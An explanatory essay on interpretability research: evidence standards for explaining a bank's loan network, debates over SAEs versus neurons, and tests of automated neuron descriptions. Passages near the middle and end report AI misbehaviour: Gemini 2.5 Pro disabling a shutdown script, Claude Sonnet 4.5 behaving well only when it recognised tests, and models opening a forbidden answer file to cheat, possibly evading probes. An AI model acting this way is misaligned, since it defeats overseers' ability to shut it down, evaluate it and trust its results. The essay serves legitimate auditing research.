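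If explanations raise the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the bank would need about 350 flawed networks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. It could do better by giving both groups the same 20 flaws, because a hard flaw would then be hard for both. But even in the most favourable case, where the auditors with explanations found all 12 flaws that the other group found and two more, only those two flaws would separate the groups. If explanations had no effect, there would still be a 50 per cent chance that the same group found both.

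The interval should be wider still if each auditor searches several networks, because one talented auditor could then account for much of the difference. Similarly, AuditBench ran each tool 896 times but covered only 14 behaviours, so we can't be sure that the best tool would also be the best at finding other behaviours.

### An evidence file for the loan network

The bank's auditors claimed that raising the income entry by 4,000 adds at least six points to the score in 95 per cent of cases. A full evidence file for the network and its explanations might contain nine items.

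| Item | What the bank would file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The auditors' sentence, including the range of applicants | Proposal |
| Held-out accuracy | The network's error rate on applications it wasn't trained on | Established practice |
| Readable rival | The error rate of the best additive model or rule list on the same applications | Proposal, though easy to do |
| Stability | The same tests on ten networks retrained on new samples of the data | Standard advice, often skipped |
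| Random baseline | The results of the same search on untrained copies of the network | Used in some research |
| Realistic interventions | Reruns of real applications with plausible changes | Used in research and some audits |
| Planted flaws | Flaws found and false accusations made, with and without explanations | Research exercises only |
| Trial with loan officers | The accuracy of their decisions with the explanations and with the score alone | Used in research, but uncommon |
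| Monitoring after launch | Regular repeats of the tests on new applications | Established for accuracy, a proposal for explanations |

Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, mostly of people at universities, suggests that ordinary practice falls far short of this file. Besides the checks described earlier, 13 of the 34 respondents had relied on some sort of sanity check. As reasons for choosing an explanation method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity and only 10 cited rigorous research. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal.

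A real pay rise would also lower the applicant's debt share, so the bank should file a second test with her income raised from 31,000 to 35,000 and her debt share lowered from 42 to 37.2 per cent.

These reruns need no human participants, so the bank can use a large sample. Suppose the auditors' claim holds for 1,930 of 2,000 applications, or 96.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 95.6 to 97.2 per cent, entirely above the 95 per cent that the bank promised. The bank could gather this evidence in an afternoon, and it would be much firmer than what the planted-flaw exercise could show about the auditors.

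The bank doesn't need every item for every use. A random baseline would add little to the auditors' claim, which is about what the network does, not how it came to do it, but the vendor's claim about unit 212 would need one. Planted flaws matter if the bank relies on explanations to find faults in its models, and the trial with officers matters if the bank says that explanations improve their decisions. A letter that tells an applicant what income would have got her accepted needs neither, though the bank must rerun her form with that income.

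The bank should compare the network with an interpretable model early, because if the interpretable model makes no more mistakes, the bank can use it instead and skip most of the other work.

Monitoring is easy to neglect because the file looks finished at launch. In the earlier lending example, two explanations predicted every test decision correctly until the bank began lending to self-employed people. Repeating the tests each month on new applications, with separate results for each new group, would have revealed the problem. Retraining the network also puts the file out of date, even if the network's accuracy stays the same.

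### Is this too much to ask?

Some of these tests need far fewer resources than others. *The Dead Salmons* points out that comparisons with random alternatives don't require retraining the original network, and that several take no more computing than running it once. Twenty random copies are enough for a single test at the 5 per cent level. Trials with people are far more expensive, and few lenders could plant 700 flaws.

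Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, an automated measure that predicts how well people do on a particular task. For example, the bank could use a certain faithfulness test for routine checks, but only after someone had run the large trial and shown that auditors find more planted flaws when explanations score higher on that test.

Several banks could share the cost of that trial, but the result might not apply to each bank's own network. In AuditBench, the tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. A lender that can't afford good evidence for a broad claim can still make a narrow one, or use a model that people can read.

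Gaming is harder to deal with, because people who know the test can aim for it. An explanation method that always named income as the main reason would be perfectly stable across retraining. The bank might also choose its questions so that its preferred explanation wins. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework can't prevent this and only requires researchers to report their choices. It adds that asking fewer questions won't help anyone present an explanation as the only one. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions can increase the number of tied explanations but can't reduce it.

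Keeping test details secret makes the tests harder to game. MIB does this with private test data, and an outside auditor could do it by planting flaws without telling the vendor what they are. Using several different tests also helps, since the method that always names income would fail if the planted flaw involved the branch.

The best objection is that these standards would stifle exploratory work. Many good ideas begin when someone notices a pattern in a few examples, and researchers would drop most of them if each required a nine-item file. The people who propose these standards mostly agree. *The Dead Salmons* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration or make publication harder.

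Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a bolder version of the objection, that interpretability might develop as deep learning did, with working methods coming before any theory of why they work. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress in their models' improving predictions, while interpretability has no such clear signal. That reply was strong when researchers judged explanations mainly by eye. It is weaker now that they can compare methods by how well they find known circuits and planted flaws, because someone with a strange idea can learn fairly quickly whether it has promise.

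An engineer who notices something odd about unit 212 can publish it, as long as she uses a verb that matches what she did. The vendor needs much better evidence, because the bank would refuse people loans based on the vendor's claim.

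## Where is the research heading?

An engineer who notices something odd about unit 212 in the loan network could spend months working out what it does, or look for the quickest way to catch the network's mistakes. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about which is the better use of her time. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, that is, to work out what every part computes. Less than a year later, a researcher who had helped convince the field that networks were hard to read argued that most of their parts are readable.

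### Simple methods first

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few active units, and those scores improved. But the team couldn't tell how much an improvement mattered, or how small the error had to be before anyone could rely on an SAE. It learned more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. For example, it had expected a detector built from a few SAE units to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong.

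The team now starts with a safety problem and picks a proxy task for it, such as hunting for planted flaws. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to solving the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer that would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, though its behavior looked like self-preservation. They didn't need to examine its activations to find this explanation or test it. When they changed the prompt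 to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful, but the researchers tested their interpretation of it by changing the prompt, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the chain of thought alone. The test shows that conflicting instructions mattered in this setting. It can't rule out that the model resists shutdown only when its instructions give it an excuse, because such a model would also have complied once the excuse was gone.

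Critics of this approach argue that proxy tasks will draw effort away from understanding models. Suppose our engineer spends six months working out how the loan network combines income and debt, while a colleague spends a week rerunning applications with altered entries. If both find the same four faults, they get the same score, because it leaves out anything else she learned about the network. Her manager will then probably fund the colleague.

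Nanda's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. If the engineer knows how the network combines income and debt, she should be able to predict its score for an unusual applicant, and her colleague may not. The team also accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of it there should be, but they think the field already does more than enough, because many researchers enjoy it most. They suggest giving exploratory projects a deadline, often about two weeks, after which the researcher has to check whether the work is leading anywhere.

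The pragmatists' case would be much weaker if their tools did well on proxy tasks and then failed on newer models. The pragmatists give the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies without announcing it.

### Assumptions first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to settle definitions and tests before adding more methods, and Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. The argument for both proposals is that an engineer who doesn't know why a tool works can't tell when it will stop working.

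*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes three problems an engineer can face when using the internal features that researchers identify. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, so switching off unit 212 might also alter how the network treats students. The same change may work on one application and fail on a very similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

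Most of this programme's results so far show the limits of existing methods, such as the finding that alignment maps could fit an algorithm to random networks. To show that stricter methods can also make discoveries, researchers could try them on a problem that the field took a long time to notice. Language models once did well on popular tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but many of them could get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences. They had learned shortcuts, such as words that tended to go with a particular answer. People discovered this by trial and error with altered test questions. *Rigorous Interpretation* expresses the hope that good interpretability methods could find such shortcuts without anyone guessing them first.

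Some evidence already suggests that useful work doesn't have to wait for this. The same paper describes Sieve, a project that trained SAEs on public programming datasets. Increasing the activations related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, improved a language model's performance on problems that needed them. This worked without proof that those activations were the only correct description of the model. If claims with carefully stated assumptions proved no more likely to replicate than other claims, there would be little reason to delay new methods in order to state their assumptions carefully.

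### Are most neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. If that is right, the groupings are more or less arbitrary, and researchers can't learn much from a neuron until a second network, the SAE, has separated its concepts.

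The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition in 2020, now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The new description is more informative, because "cats and cars" would not have led anyone to expect flames. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

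Cammarata attributes many apparently mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related uses as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

His strongest evidence comes from image models. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He later trained a version with the same size and training data but a better design, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The new model had no more neurons than the original, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to be what made the original unreadable.

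The language-model figures are less certain. A neuron in these models can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's openly available model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Some readers compared the 90 per cent with a figure of 1.7 per cent from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. The two aren't comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, because the earlier project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, with different tools and a different measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata has now gone back to GPT-2 XL and reckons that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one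 main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four points either way. But the two projects still used different tools and standards, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.7 per cent comes from better explanations and how much from a more generous definition.

### What counts as one job

One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to text about the *Titanic*. It can also respond, more weakly, to text about other voyages or steam engines. Depending on how broadly we define a subject, the neuron responds to one subject or to two or three. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and asks people to treat it as a rough guide.

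According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who worked on AxBench, objects that a large number of examples is not a rigorous evaluation. The essay's method invites this worry because Cammarata recommends looking for a link between two things, and someone determined to find one usually can.

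Sometimes the different inputs a neuron responds to really are linked. He found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses in an encoded form that looks like random letters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This is much better evidence of a link than a clever label, because the decoded addresses could easily have contained no such words.

A control would help to distinguish discoveries like this from ingenious descriptions. Researchers could create artificial neurons by adding together the activations of two real ones chosen at random, then have the same people and AI tools describe a mixture of real and artificial neurons without knowing which were which. The figure for Qwen3-32B would be impressive if they found "one main job" for only 20 per cent of the artificial neurons, but very weak evidence about the real ones if they found one for 90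 per cent of the artificial neurons as well.

Jacob Hilton raises a different objection, that neurons are not circuits. Even if the bank could label every neuron in its loan network, it would still have to work out how they combine to produce a refusal. Nanda has a similar worry about safety. In the Hindustan Times example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is absurd, but it illustrates how a picture of the model may be incomplete even if it correctly describes what each neuron usually does.

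### The technical paper

In November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not simply repeat the audit behind the 90 per cent figure. The researchers also report a more modest finding, that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, but that some really do have unrelated roles.

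To test how many activations matter, they first removed, for each piece of text, the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the neurons they were studying. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, but it is less reassuring to a safety auditor, because an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

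AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. First, another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, the model used them to estimate a neuron's strong activations word by word. When the researchers replaced a removed neuron with these estimates, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Third, models used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

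The last result is the most striking, because a wrong description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of real text. The 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because passages about Colorado are easy to tell from random ones. Telling them from passages about Utah would be a better test. A detector with that accuracy would also raise many false alarms about a neuron that rarely fires, just as METR's detector would for rare behaviour.

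Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline. The gap between the scores for random directions and real neurons matters more to the argument than any single score, as the tests of SAEs on random networks showed.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes independent tests of the findings more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

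*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by these inputs, but only one if judged by its output, because it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

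By the second standard, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Their results also lend some support to Hilton's objection, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so an engineer could interpret them, but she would have to consider many of them together.

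The neuron programme would fail if random directions turned out to be almost as easy to describe and predict as neurons. It would also be in doubt if researchers labelled nearly all of a model's neurons and still couldn't predict what the model would do in unfamiliar situations.

### Who checks the AI interpreter?

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and current models have many more, so people can't examine them all by hand. Researchers now give much of the work to AI agents, but the agents' instructions can reflect what the researchers already believe. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the view that neurons with several unrelated meanings are widespread, and use several agents to describe them. Tigges and colleagues looked for a few roles per neuron and mostly found one or two. A useful test would run both systems on the same neurons and compare how well their descriptions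 predict the neurons' responses to the next thousand passages.

An automated description can also leave out the most important fact about a neuron. The existing description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because the software that wrote it used only the texts that made the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap noticed the omission because they also examined the output; rereading those texts would not have revealed it.

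Other tools use one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary sentences, instead of analyzing individual neurons. An auditor can read "the model suspects that this is a test" without training in the subject. But one such tool, known as an NLA, is itself a black box, according to its developers. They can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the tool may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

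Suppose the bank uses a tool like this on the language model that assesses its loans, and the tool reports that the model is "concerned about the applicant's postcode". The tool may have read this from the activations, or it may have detected that the text was a loan application and guessed, since it was trained on many articles about biased lending. The bank could check by giving the tool activations from applications with no postcode. If the tool still reported concern about the postcode, the bank would know that it was guessing.

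Until someone does such checks, these descriptions, like a model's account of itself, are best used as a source of ideas about what to test. They would deserve more trust if they helped auditors find planted flaws that the auditors missed when they could only chat with the model.

### Evidence before a release

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company's usual tests found a harmful behaviour rate of zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of harmful behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

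Nanda's team regards this as a good example of useful interpretability research. The researchers had a clear problem and used a simple method. The field had spent far more effort on SAEs, which did no better than this kind of steering.

The result showed that Anthropic couldn't take the zero at face value. It didn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because test scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour and the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Altering activations can also disturb a model in other ways, so the 8 per cent has to be compared with the rate after subtracting random directions of the same size. The finding didn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

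This sort of evidence may matter more if auditors can rely less on models' written reasoning, as is already the case with GPT-6 Astra. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons could help. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

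They also looked at models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who relied on ordinary questions to check such a model might conclude that it was safe to release, and a test of the model's internals could change that decision.

Developers may spoil this evidence if they also use it for training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and an answer file they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then added a probe for cheating to the training signal, and says this sharply reduced the behaviour. So far it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of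 the leading ones.

A model trained this way might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe's reading would look equally good in both cases, so an auditor would need a different test, such as checking whether the model had opened the file. On a task with no file to check, the auditor would want a second probe that the developer had never used in training.

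### Fashions and benchmarks

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warned in June 2026 that people's understanding of AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. Potts doesn't dispute that much remains unknown, but he thinks talk of a crisis in interpretability is overdone. He says interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other part of AI. Researchers who work on the later stages of training language models have also faced contradictory results, and apparent breakthroughs that came from contaminated data, but they carried on without declaring a crisis.

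He is more critical of how the field chooses its methods. In August 2024 he wrote that researchers were converging on SAEs too early, with no record of successes to justify ignoring the alternatives. Critical evaluations made little difference until influential supporters of SAEs began to have doubts, and then opinion suddenly turned against them. The same could easily happen with neurons. Several people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic event within days, before Goodfire had published the technical paper.

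Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals needs freedom to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts partly sympathises, but he began his career in linguistics, where people still joke that Noam Chomsky's *The Minimalist Program* (1995) has never become more than a programme. Without benchmarks, he says, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and an outsider with a good idea has no way to prove it. He and his colleagues built AxBench in a few months with little money, whereas he estimates that the computing power to train one large public collection of SAEs would cost more than $200,000.
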